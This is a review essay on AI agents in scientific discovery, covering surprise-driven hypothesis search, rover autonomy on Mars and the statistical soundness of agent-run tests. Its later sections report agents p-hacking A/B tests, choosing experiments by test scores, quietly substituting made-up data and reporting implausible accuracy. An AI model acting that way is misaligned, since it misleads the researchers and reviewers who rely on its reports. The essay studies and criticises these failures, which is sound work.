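AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To add one, the base model reads the experiments and results on a branch and proposes something to test next. The system chooses the branch with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, and a version of the UCB rule:

$$\text{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprises at or below } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

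$N(H)$ is the number of visits to hypothesis $H$ and everything below it, and $C$ sets the strength of the exploration bonus. A surprise raises the score of every hypothesis above it on the branch, so the search returns to branches that have produced surprises. The bonus also sends the search to rarely visited branches. In the original version, the number of new hypotheses under a node could grow only slowly as visits increased, which kept the search from concentrating its hypotheses under one node.

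Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than the alternatives, which included independent sampling and a greedy tree search without the exploration bonus, and was the best method on 17 datasets. With a newer reasoning model, o4-mini, the greedy search did just as well. They suggest that the bonus helped less because the newer model repeated itself less.

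The revision also uses two techniques from Bayesian optimisation. It starts with eight varied hypotheses before applying the search rule, and it tests several hypotheses at once. On two cancer datasets, running 500 experiments in parallel took about eight hours, as long as running 100 one at a time.

### Were people surprised too?

A language model's surprise is useful only if it is related to what people don't know. Agarwal and colleagues asked people to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three raters for each. They came from four versions of the search. One used Bayesian surprise as its reward, and the other three asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

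| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's own rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's own rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's own rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

This large difference makes a good case for comparing a model's beliefs before and after a result instead of asking for its opinion of a hypothesis. The raters had a master's degree or doctorate in a broad range of technical subjects, were recruited through the survey site Prolific, and spent about a minute on each hypothesis, so the paper's abstract overstates their expertise when it calls them "domain experts". More expertise might not have changed the result much, though, because raters who knew a dataset well were surprised about as often as those who didn't (62 and 64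 per cent).

People found the hypotheses that surprised them no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too vague to measure well. A simpler reading is that surprise doesn't predict either one. The survey can't show which reading is right. People were asked whether it would be useful to know if each hypothesis was true, so they were judging the topic rather than the finding.

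### Surprises that should have been expected

If an agent discovers that income predicts savings in one region, finding the same pattern in the next region shouldn't be much of a surprise. The original AutoDiscovery could still count it as one, because the system measured each prior belief without showing the model its earlier findings. To see how often this happened, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave experts in neuroscience and social science some of the system's hypotheses along with the most similar earlier results. The experts judged that earlier findings had pointed to the answer for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

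The team then let GPT-5-mini read the 25 most similar earlier findings before it gave its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53, a net drop of about 37 per cent. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16 per cent of the original number appeared because the earlier findings had sometimes pushed the model's belief in the wrong direction. Showing the model the entire history cost far more and worked slightly less well.

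Rewarding only the surprises that remained made almost no difference to how many the search found, because the reward comes after the system has already used part of its budget on the experiment. Choosing hypotheses more carefully beforehand did help. The new search drops a candidate if earlier findings already change the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. It also removes near-duplicates and picks the candidate least similar to what it has already tested. Over 500 experiments, it found about 41 more surprises than the original search, a gain of 31 per cent. Removing duplicates from the original search accounted for roughly half of that gain.

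The search used GPT-5-mini to choose its hypotheses, and the gain in surprises was measured with the same model and retrieval method. The search may therefore have become better at finding what GPT-5-mini in particular rates as surprising. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the filter could discard a hypothesis worth revisiting with stronger evidence.

### Surprise, truth and importance

Surprise measures a change in the model's beliefs, and a false result can change beliefs as easily as a true one. Rewarding surprise may favour errors, because correct code will often confirm what the model expected, while faulty code may produce anything. If 2 per cent of analyses contain faulty code, they could easily make up much more than 2 per cent of the surprises. Chance patterns can be overrepresented for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that 98 per cent of 175 analyses followed their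 plans faithfully, but these came from one dataset, and members of the team did the checking. A faithful analysis can still be misleading if its plan omits something important.

*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) gives an example from a dataset on hurricanes that records how feminine each storm's name is and how many people it killed. AutoDiscovery's most surprising result concerned a U-shaped relation between femininity and property damage. The model's belief in this relation fell from 0.73 to 0.26, so the top-ranked finding was that one of the system's own hypotheses was probably wrong. Chen and colleagues' system traced the apparent link between names and deaths to the 1960s, when all the storms in the data had female names and several were catastrophic. This explanation is more useful because it accounts for the pattern, whereas AutoDiscovery treated each hypothesis about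 names separately.

Chen and colleagues also compared the systems on 40 datasets. A language model judged 9.3 per cent of AutoDiscovery's claims to be both well supported and valuable, compared with 12.3 per cent for a plain coding agent and 24.5 per cent for StatefulDiscovery. The gap between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent could be due to chance. Each system could run only 40 pieces of code per dataset, which gives a tree search little opportunity to identify promising branches. Chen and colleagues also designed both the winning system and the scoring, although two human raters broadly agreed with the model's judgments. The result still counts against AutoDiscovery, because an agent that searches for surprises should do better than one that doesn't.

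Agarwal and colleagues call surprise a proxy and don't equate it with truth. They say that open-ended systems still need academic scepticism and peer review. In defence of the proxy, they cite Shi and Evans (2023), who found that papers with improbable combinations of content tend to have more impact. But authors and reviewers had already vetted those papers, unlike AutoDiscovery's surprises. The defence is stronger if the system's output is treated as a list of leads for people to check.

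Some evidence suggests that the leads can be good. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which co-developed AutoDiscovery, announced that the system had found an unexpected signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public dataset, and that researchers at the health organisation Providence had then confirmed it. But users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses within a few months of the public launch, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), and we can't estimate a success rate from one success. To judge the method, we would need to know how many surprises people followed up and how many of those failed.

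### Do agents explore enough by themselves?

AutoDiscovery's scaffold decides when to explore, and language models seem much worse at deciding this on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. The UCB rule tried both and gradually settled on the better one. The language models usually picked one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one.

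More exploring doesn't always help. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test in which language models could explore three simulated environments for up to 100 steps, without a task. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks in the same environments using the results of that exploration. When the exploration was poor, it could do worse than with no exploration. A stronger model might be better at ignoring unhelpful information, so the size of this effect may not carry over to larger agents.

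Amayuelas and colleagues think the problem lies in how these agents work. They argue that a language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so asking for more varied answers only draws different samples from the same distribution. They call an agent curious if it predicts how the world will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from the results, chooses actions in order to learn from them, and keeps what it learned after its context is cleared. One objection is that models already learn within a conversation, because their predictions improve as results accumulate in the context. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses the improvement when the context is cleared.

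Amayuelas and colleagues argue for a definition that covers both how an agent chooses actions and whether its weights change. The part about choosing actions seems more important, because an agent can save its conclusions in a file, and they accept that memory could substitute for changing the weights up to a point. They count AutoDiscovery among the few systems that choose their next step based on what they expect to learn, although people still supply its datasets. They report no experiments, but they propose a useful test in which an agent chooses between two actions that are about equally good for its task, to see whether it prefers the more informative one.

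When the options are already listed, a scaffold can make up for much of an agent's weakness at exploration, since the UCB rule takes only a line or two of code. Helping an agent that has to think of the options itself is harder. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that tracks unexplored directions, but with one small model the share of runs that explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent.

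## What changes when the agent explores a physical place?

A wrong choice can do more harm when an agent explores a physical place than when a software agent tests a poor hypothesis and wastes some computing time. A rover that drives to the wrong rock can waste a day and may never return to a better one it passed. It can also get stuck, as NASA's Spirit rover did in 2009 when it drove into soft sand on Mars and never got out. People can't steer a rover around such hazards in real time, because a signal from Earth can take about twenty minutes to arrive and the rover usually receives new commands only once per Martian day.

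The robots that Langley imagined on Venus and the ocean floor would face harder conditions than a Mars rover. Thick cloud hides the surface of Venus, so a rover there would start without detailed satellite maps, and a vehicle on the ocean floor would have only coarse ones. Engineers have made far more progress on getting robots to navigate on their own than on getting them to do science.

### Finding the way

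Langley divides robotic exploration into four functions:

- **Localisation:** working out the robot's position and direction by comparing its sensor readings with what it would expect at each possible position.
- **Target selection:** choosing which places to visit and in what order.
- **Navigation:** planning a route and avoiding obstacles along it.
- **Mapping:** adding new readings to a description of the area.

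An error in one function affects the others. A robot that is wrong about its position will put the next rock in the wrong place on its map, and may then plan a route through the rock.

NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since 2021, now does much of this work itself. It first used Mars Global Localization in regular operations in February 2026. According to NASA, the system compares panoramas from the rover's cameras with terrain maps made from orbit, and finds the rover's position to within about 25 cm in two minutes. This wouldn't work on Langley's Venus, where the rover would have no such maps.

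The Perseverance rover navigates with AutoNav, which steers it around obstacles between waypoints. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) puts the total distance driven by October 2026 at 45.22 km, a record for any vehicle on another world. The rover also has an On Board Planner, which reschedules activities on the spot to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026).

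People normally choose the Perseverance rover's waypoints, but in December 2025 engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, joined ten-metre segments into routes, and criticised and revised its own plans. The engineers then checked the commands in a simulation of the rover. Perseverance drove 210 metres on one of these routes and, two days later, 246 metres on another.

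NASA's description of the route as made "without the input of human route planners" is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, for example, photographs from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly than the overhead images Claude had used. The engineers estimate that the method could halve planning time. Claude did this work on Earth, so it saved the planners work but did not make the rover more independent.

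Even a perfect map would not be a scientific account of a place. Most robot maps are grids of values such as height or temperature. Some systems also label what they detect, but Langley considers this work much less advanced. A map of the sea floor might show that one species lives mainly around vents, but a scientific account would include whether the animals depend on the heat or the nutrients, and a prediction of where else to find them.

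### Surviving, doing no harm and reporting back

Langley lists further demands on a robot that works alone. To survive, it has to prefer safe routes and firm ground, and perhaps make general observations instead of spending its energy on one phenomenon. It also has to cope when conditions change permanently. Langley (2020) argues in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* that researchers have separately studied the abilities this requires but have not combined them in one system.

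The robot should also avoid damaging what it studies, both for ethical reasons and because contamination can spoil the results. It might go around fragile structures and watch organisms from a distance until it understands their behaviour. But some studies involve deliberate damage. The Perseverance rover grinds away a patch of rock about 5 cm across before most scans with one of its instruments.

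Langley wants the robot to choose what is scientifically interesting by comparing each new thing with its current models and giving priority to whatever they explain badly. This can conflict with the robot's survival. A steep cliff may expose layers of rock that are visible nowhere else, but the robot could fall there. Langley's list doesn't cover how much risk a discovery is worth, so the mission's designers would have to decide.

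The last problem is limited bandwidth. A robot that can't send all its data home has to summarise them, and Langley points out that scientific laws and models are naturally compact. He suggests sending these along with how well they fit the measurements, and giving priority to results that depart from earlier models. But scientists who receive only a law and a measure of fit may be unable to find a mistake in the readings behind it. They would need at least some of the raw data, particularly for the surprising results.

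### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is the best-established system for choosing scientific targets on Mars. JPL first used it on the Opportunity rover in 2010, and has used it routinely on Curiosity since 2016 and on Perseverance since 2022. On the two newer rovers, it aims a laser that vaporises tiny spots of rock. An instrument then identifies the elements in the rock from the light the vapour gives off.

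The laser needs a precise target, and people can't choose one until they have pictures from the rover's new position. AEGIS uses the hours after a drive that would otherwise go to waste. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, describe the steps on Perseverance:

1. The rover takes a stereo photograph, which also gives distances.
2. A program called Rockster finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, which it treats as possible rocks.
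3. AEGIS measures each outline's size, shape, brightness, distance and orientation.
4. It removes candidates that are too small, out of range or at an uncertain distance, and any that would require pointing the instrument near the Sun or firing the laser at the rover.
5. It ranks the rest by criteria the scientists have set, and marks the centre of the winner so that the instrument can aim at it.

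AEGIS's default criteria favour pale outcrop, because bedrock is usually paler than the loose soil around it. Suppose a picture contains a pale slab 4 metres away, a dark boulder at 3 metres and a larger pale slab far beyond the laser's range. AEGIS would exclude the distant slab and probably choose the pale slab at 4 metres.

The 2017 study *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* found that, as Curiosity crossed 2.5 km of new terrain, AEGIS chose the material the scientists most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. According to JPL, the rate over the first four years was above 86 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for blind pointing. Blind pointing is a fair comparison because the only other choice at that point in the day is to measure nothing.

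By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance. During one 83-day drive by Perseverance, AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets the laser measured. JPL credits AEGIS with raising Curiosity's rate of laser measurements by 25 per cent, although its figures show a 22 per cent rise, from 255 to 311 shots per Martian day.

AEGIS's failures are mostly mundane. It sometimes picks a pale patch of soil between rocks when the rocks are few, small or dark. In one case, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and the Sun in the picture, and AEGIS found no usable target. After that, the team usually pointed the camera elsewhere.

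The percentages measure how well AEGIS follows the scientists' preferences, not whether it recognises something new. It judges a rock by its appearance before anyone knows its chemistry. Some of its choices turned out to be important, including the rock with the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured. On Perseverance, an AEGIS target gave the first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater. In both cases AEGIS supplied the measurement, and people recognised its significance and decided what to do next. Langley's robot would favour a dark rock for being strange, while AEGIS with its default settings would tend to choose a pale one instead.

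### Staying longer on an interesting spot

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, goes a step further by changing its plan in response to chemistry. It usually scans an area of about 5 by 7 mm overnight, in 2,337 steps of 10 seconds each. Longer measurements would be more precise, but there isn't time to make them at every step.

Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, describe how the software chooses where to stay. After each measurement it reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, roughly one for each element of interest. It compares this list, $\psi$, with a list of weights, $w$, for each kind of material the scientists want to find:

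$$\text{score} = \frac{w \cdot \psi}{|w|\,|\psi|}$$

The numerator is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. In the rules the team trained on earlier Martian data, a score above zero makes PIXL stay for another 30 seconds. The rule for chromium gives chromium a weight of about 0.87 and iron about −0.13. If these were the only signals, a point with 1 unit of chromium and 4 of iron would give 0.87 − 0.52 = 0.35, and PIXL would stay. With 10 units of iron, the sum would be −0.43, and PIXL would move on. Because the sum is divided by the lengths of the lists, the score depends on the pattern of elements, not on the overall strength of the signal.

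Lawson and colleagues tested the rules on scans made after those in the training data. They counted a point as a real target if a fuller analysis on Earth showed the material above a set concentration.

| Material | Real targets where PIXL stayed | Other points where it stayed | Share of stays on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 126 of 128 (98.4%) | 19 | 87% |
| Phosphorus oxide | 54 of 58 (93.1%) | 22 | 71% |
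| Titanium oxide | 25 of 29 (86.2%) | 31 | 45% |
| Carbonates | 68 of 556 (12.2%) | 85 | 44% |

The false positive rate, which the paper emphasises, was below 0.7 per cent for every rule, but it is a share of more than 13,000 points, nearly all of them uninteresting. The last column is a better guide to how well PIXL used its extra time, although some of the "other" points contained the right material at a concentration just below the cut-off.

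Carbonates are hard to identify because PIXL can't detect carbon directly. Scientists infer them partly by comparing the instrument's two detectors, but the software on Mars adds the two signals. This probably also explains the false copper detections. PIXL stayed at 21 points because of apparent copper, but only 4 had high concentrations. Most of the others were artefacts of diffraction, in which crystals scatter X-rays strongly in particular directions. People noticed because the copper signal differed so much between the detectors.

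Measuring for longer also helped to remove artefacts. In one scan, the short measurements seemed to show zinc and yttrium in a group of minerals called spinels. With the extra time included, neither element was above the detection limit. The team found no new trace elements of interest this way, but they avoided a false finding, and the extra measurements typically take 22.5 minutes in a scan of about ten hours.

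PIXL uses its long measurements on the first matches it finds, which may not be the best. On one rock it had used all 45 by point 1,254. Simulations showed that with more available, it would have taken long measurements at three later points rich in zirconium, an element the team particularly wanted to find. A program that weighed the expected information gain of each long measurement against what might come later could have saved some for those points.

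Marine robots can adapt in similar ways. MBARI, an ocean research institute in California, designs vehicles that recognise features such as fronts, where different bodies of water meet, and sample them more intensively. *Away Team Droid Tech* (2024) describes sea-floor trials of a robot arm that automates biological sampling. The trials took place off Costa Rica and near Santorini.

### A rover that tests hypotheses

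AEGIS and PIXL perform part of the exploration half of Langley's loop. They choose targets and collect data, but people supply the criteria, interpret the results and form the hypotheses. In field tests in Arizona and Utah, a rover called Zoë came closer to performing the discovery half.

Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, gave Zoë six possible origins for the ground at each site, such as deposition by rivers, lakes or seas, volcanic activity, and alteration by hot water. Scientists used aerial images to divide each site into units and estimated how likely each origin was for each unit. Zoë stored these estimates as a stack of maps, one for each origin.

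Zoë explored in a closed loop. At each stop, it measured the light reflected from the ground, and its software identified minerals from the spectrum. The scientists had written a table listing which origins could produce each mineral. Zoë used this table to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then drove to the most uncertain place within 50 metres.

It measured uncertainty crudely, by counting the origins still possible at a place. A place with three possible origins, at 90, 5 and 5 per cent, would count as more uncertain than one split evenly between two, although the first has an entropy of 0.57 bits and the second has 1 bit.

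At the Utah site, Zoë made 4.5 stops per hour when it chose its own route and 0.5 when scientists directed every step. It also collected more than three times as many spectra per hour with its main instrument when it chose its own route. Noe Dobrea and colleagues count this as a higher scientific yield, but found that the extra data did not change the conclusions about the site's origin. The probabilities had usually settled after 10 to 20 measurements.

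The conclusions were mostly good. The scientists had favoured hot water and mild metamorphism as origins in their initial maps, but Zoë's measurements made rivers, lakes or seas more likely for nearly all the units it visited. A geologist who surveyed the site independently agreed that rivers and lakes had laid down the material, but also found signs of later alteration. The scientists directing the rover had likewise described sediment that was later altered. Zoë's maps treated the origins as competing explanations, so they could show that two remained likely but not that one had followed the other.

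The previous year's tests had gone worse because one entry in the table was incomplete. Kaolinite, a clay mineral, can form through hot water or through weathering in soil, but the table linked it only to hot water, so Zoë repeatedly drew the wrong conclusion when it found kaolinite. More measurements couldn't correct this because the rover interpreted them all with the same table. Noe Dobrea and colleagues concluded that people need to review the maps between drives.

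So Zoë tested hypotheses on site, but it didn't form any. If it found a mineral that fitted none of the listed origins, the scientists would have to rewrite the list. No comparable system is in routine use on Mars, and scientists on Earth still choose between explanations for what is found there.

Langley proposes testing more capable robots first in simulations, then in well-understood places on Earth, and only then in unfamiliar ones. The kaolinite mistake suggests a test for the second stage. Researchers could leave an entry out of the table, send the robot to a site whose history they already know, and see whether it works out that the table is wrong.

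## How can a machine's hypothesis be tested so that others can trust the result?

Zoë's repeated findings of kaolinite were a poor test of where the ground came from, because each new sample could only strengthen the hot-water explanation. A better test would have been to look for a second mineral that hot water leaves behind and weathering doesn't, because its absence would have counted against that explanation.

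### Designing a test that can fail

A good test could produce a result that counts against the hypothesis. It changes one thing at a time, so a difference in the outcome has only one likely cause. The designer also needs to state, before running the test, which comparison will be used to judge the hypothesis.

Suppose an agent claims that its new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. It switches to the new method but also doubles the training time, and accuracy rises from 80 to 83 per cent. The extra time alone might have caused the increase. A fair test would give the old method the same extra time, run both methods with several random seeds, and specify beforehand how small a difference would refute the claim.

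According to Ding and colleagues, agents mostly check easier things, such as whether the hypothesis is specific, whether the code ran and whether a metric changed. One system they describe starts from a published paper and keeps revising the method until the score improves. The gain may come from an incidental change in the code rather than the credited idea. Agents also often use a single random seed and don't estimate how much the results vary, so a reader can't tell a small gain from noise. Ding and colleagues don't count how often each fault occurs.

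They also cite an experiment in which language models proposed hypotheses from only a topic and a research question. The proposals drifted from the original researchers' conclusion and came closer only as the models received more details of those researchers' experiment. By then, people had done much of the design work.

Reading a finished study is an unreliable way to find out what went wrong in it. In another experiment that Ding and colleagues cite, researchers repeated an agent's run with one step changed. Rerunning it this way identified the decision that caused an outcome far more reliably than asking a language model, which did little better than guessing.

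### Why scale breeds artefacts

Even well-designed tests sometimes give false positives, and an agent can run far more tests than a person. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test has 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when there is no effect. About 8 true hypotheses pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only about one in seven of the hypotheses that pass is true.

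| | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| The same, after retesting every finding on new data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 500 of 1,000 hypotheses are true | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The quality of the hypotheses therefore matters as much as the quality of the tests. The robot scientist Adam tested only 20 hypotheses, and proposed each one because of similar genes in other organisms. If an agent instead tries every pair of columns in a large dataset, each hypothesis is much less likely to be true.

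Instead of retesting, researchers can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 per cent for 1,000 tests and makes even one false positive unlikely. But it makes real effects harder to detect, and researchers can apply it only if they know how many tests the agent ran.

Reporting only the best result hides how many attempts the agent made. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no effect, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers that chance. Reporting only the best run also inflates scores. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above the method's average.

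*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested dropping days with unfavourable results. Both are examples of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired answer. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches, but with an agent each extra comparison takes little extra work. The agent's developers now audit finished sessions for p-hacking.

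### Choosing the result after seeing it

An agent can also select results without anyone asking it to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested this with two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and save the test data for one final check. If they use the test data to pick a version, that version's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how well it works.

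The researchers gave each system sets of five experiments and let it pick the best. They then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist-v2 picked that experiment 82 per cent of the time before the swap and 31.5 per cent after it. It picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 0 per cent of the time before and 49 per cent after. Agent Laboratory changed less, from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent for the best and from 1 to 10 per cent for the worst.

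The AI Scientist-v2 also tended to choose easy datasets when it had the best previous score on each. The easiest fifth made up 47 per cent of its choices, compared with 18 per cent without the scores.

Neither system seemed to train on the test data or to deliberately report the more flattering of two metrics. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and they didn't always disclose this in their papers. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test data, which should have limited accuracy to about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy between 97 and 100 per cent in four of its 20 runs.

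Such problems are hard to spot in a finished paper. A language model looking for them was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When also given the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

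Selective reporting is even harder to detect when every analysis is reasonable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

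The agents tended to report what they had been told to believe. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 72 per cent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. In one case, two agents got almost the same slightly negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to adjust for them.

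An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the 160 reported analyses. A majority of the human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses they checked. For each one, they saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 others. An entire run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data. If $T$ is the result of a randomly chosen acceptable analysis and $t_0$ is the reported result, the "m-value" is:

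$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

If 1.5 per cent of the analyses give a result as low as the reported one, its m-value is 0.03. To estimate m-values for the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 acceptable analyses from agents for about $100. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random choice.

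The m-value is a good warning sign, but it can't show which analysis is right. A careful statistician may have a good reason to choose an unusual method, and a typical result can be wrong if most of the agents make the same mistake.

Some evidence also suggests that agents resist pressure to find a particular result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents were told to pick, from several defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of their estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other, and both changes could be due to chance. The instruction had more effect on how the agents judged the hypothesis. One more often counted it as supported if either of two estimates was significant. The percentages cover all the estimates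 in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one estimate each agent reported, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

### Trying to refute a hypothesis with POPPER

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tests a hypothesis repeatedly while controlling the error rate. They named it POPPER after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses.

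POPPER starts with a broad claim, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune signal. One agent works out a measurable effect that should exist if the claim is true, and states the null hypothesis that there is no such effect. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects tests that have too little to do with the main claim. A second agent then runs the test and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

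POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet at fair or worse odds. A gambler who starts with £1 and keeps reinvesting everything in such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. In the same way, POPPER multiplies the e-values and, for a 5 per cent error rate, accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20.

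Suppose three tests give e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12. The running product is 4, then 2, then 24, which passes the threshold of 20. The second test still counts even though it lowers the product, so the agent can't improve its case by leaving it out. The agent can also stop or continue after any test without raising the error rate above 5 per cent. Repeating ordinary tests until one is significant would raise it above that level.

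The conversion from p-values is:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, which fits the published example below, the e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 correspond to p-values of about 0.016, 1 and 0.0017. Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

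In the example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The target error rate was 10 per cent, so the threshold was 10.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
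| Do variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

(The third test produced no p-value, but the published total implies that POPPER counted it as 0.5.)

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions, one of which is that if the main null hypothesis is true, so is the null hypothesis of every smaller test. The second test in the table may break this assumption. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes could both be more active in tissues with many immune cells, even if neither affected the other. A strong correlation would then be real without being evidence of regulation.

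POPPER must also choose each test without using the data it is about to analyse, so the design agent receives only descriptions of the datasets, such as column names. However, the base model may have been trained on papers based on the same public databases, and could choose a test because its training data included the result. The last assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

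Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the data so that every hypothesis should fail. They used DiscoveryBench, a set of hypotheses from published research, and two sets about genes and immune signals. The table gives the percentage of false hypotheses each method accepted when the target was 10 per cent.

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
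| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

POPPER's error rate was close to its target on all three, and it accepted about 60 per cent of the true hypotheses. But shuffling also destroys many of the misleading correlations found in real data, like the possible one between ZAP70 and interleukin-2, so the error rate on real data could be higher. With a weaker base model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

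Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 task but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in accuracy.

POPPER also needs valid p-values, and agents are not reliable at calculating them. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 425 questions about real datasets and compared their answers with reference analyses. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58 per cent of the harder questions, and reached it with a p-value close to the reference on only 31 per cent. In one cancer dataset, a few extreme points created an apparent link between mutations and tumour purity. The model detected these points but still used linear regression, although a rank-based test found no significant link. A p-value can differ from the reference without being wrong, because more than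 one method can be defensible, but a wrong yes-or-no conclusion is harder to justify.

Even with perfect p-values, POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If it tested 1,000 hypotheses at a 10 per cent error rate, and 10 of them were true, it would accept about 6 true ones and up to 99 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the share of false discoveries to future work.

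### Keeping a record that others can check

Other people need a record of an agent's hypotheses to judge how many it tried. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that makes an agent log its hypotheses, evidence and beliefs as it works.

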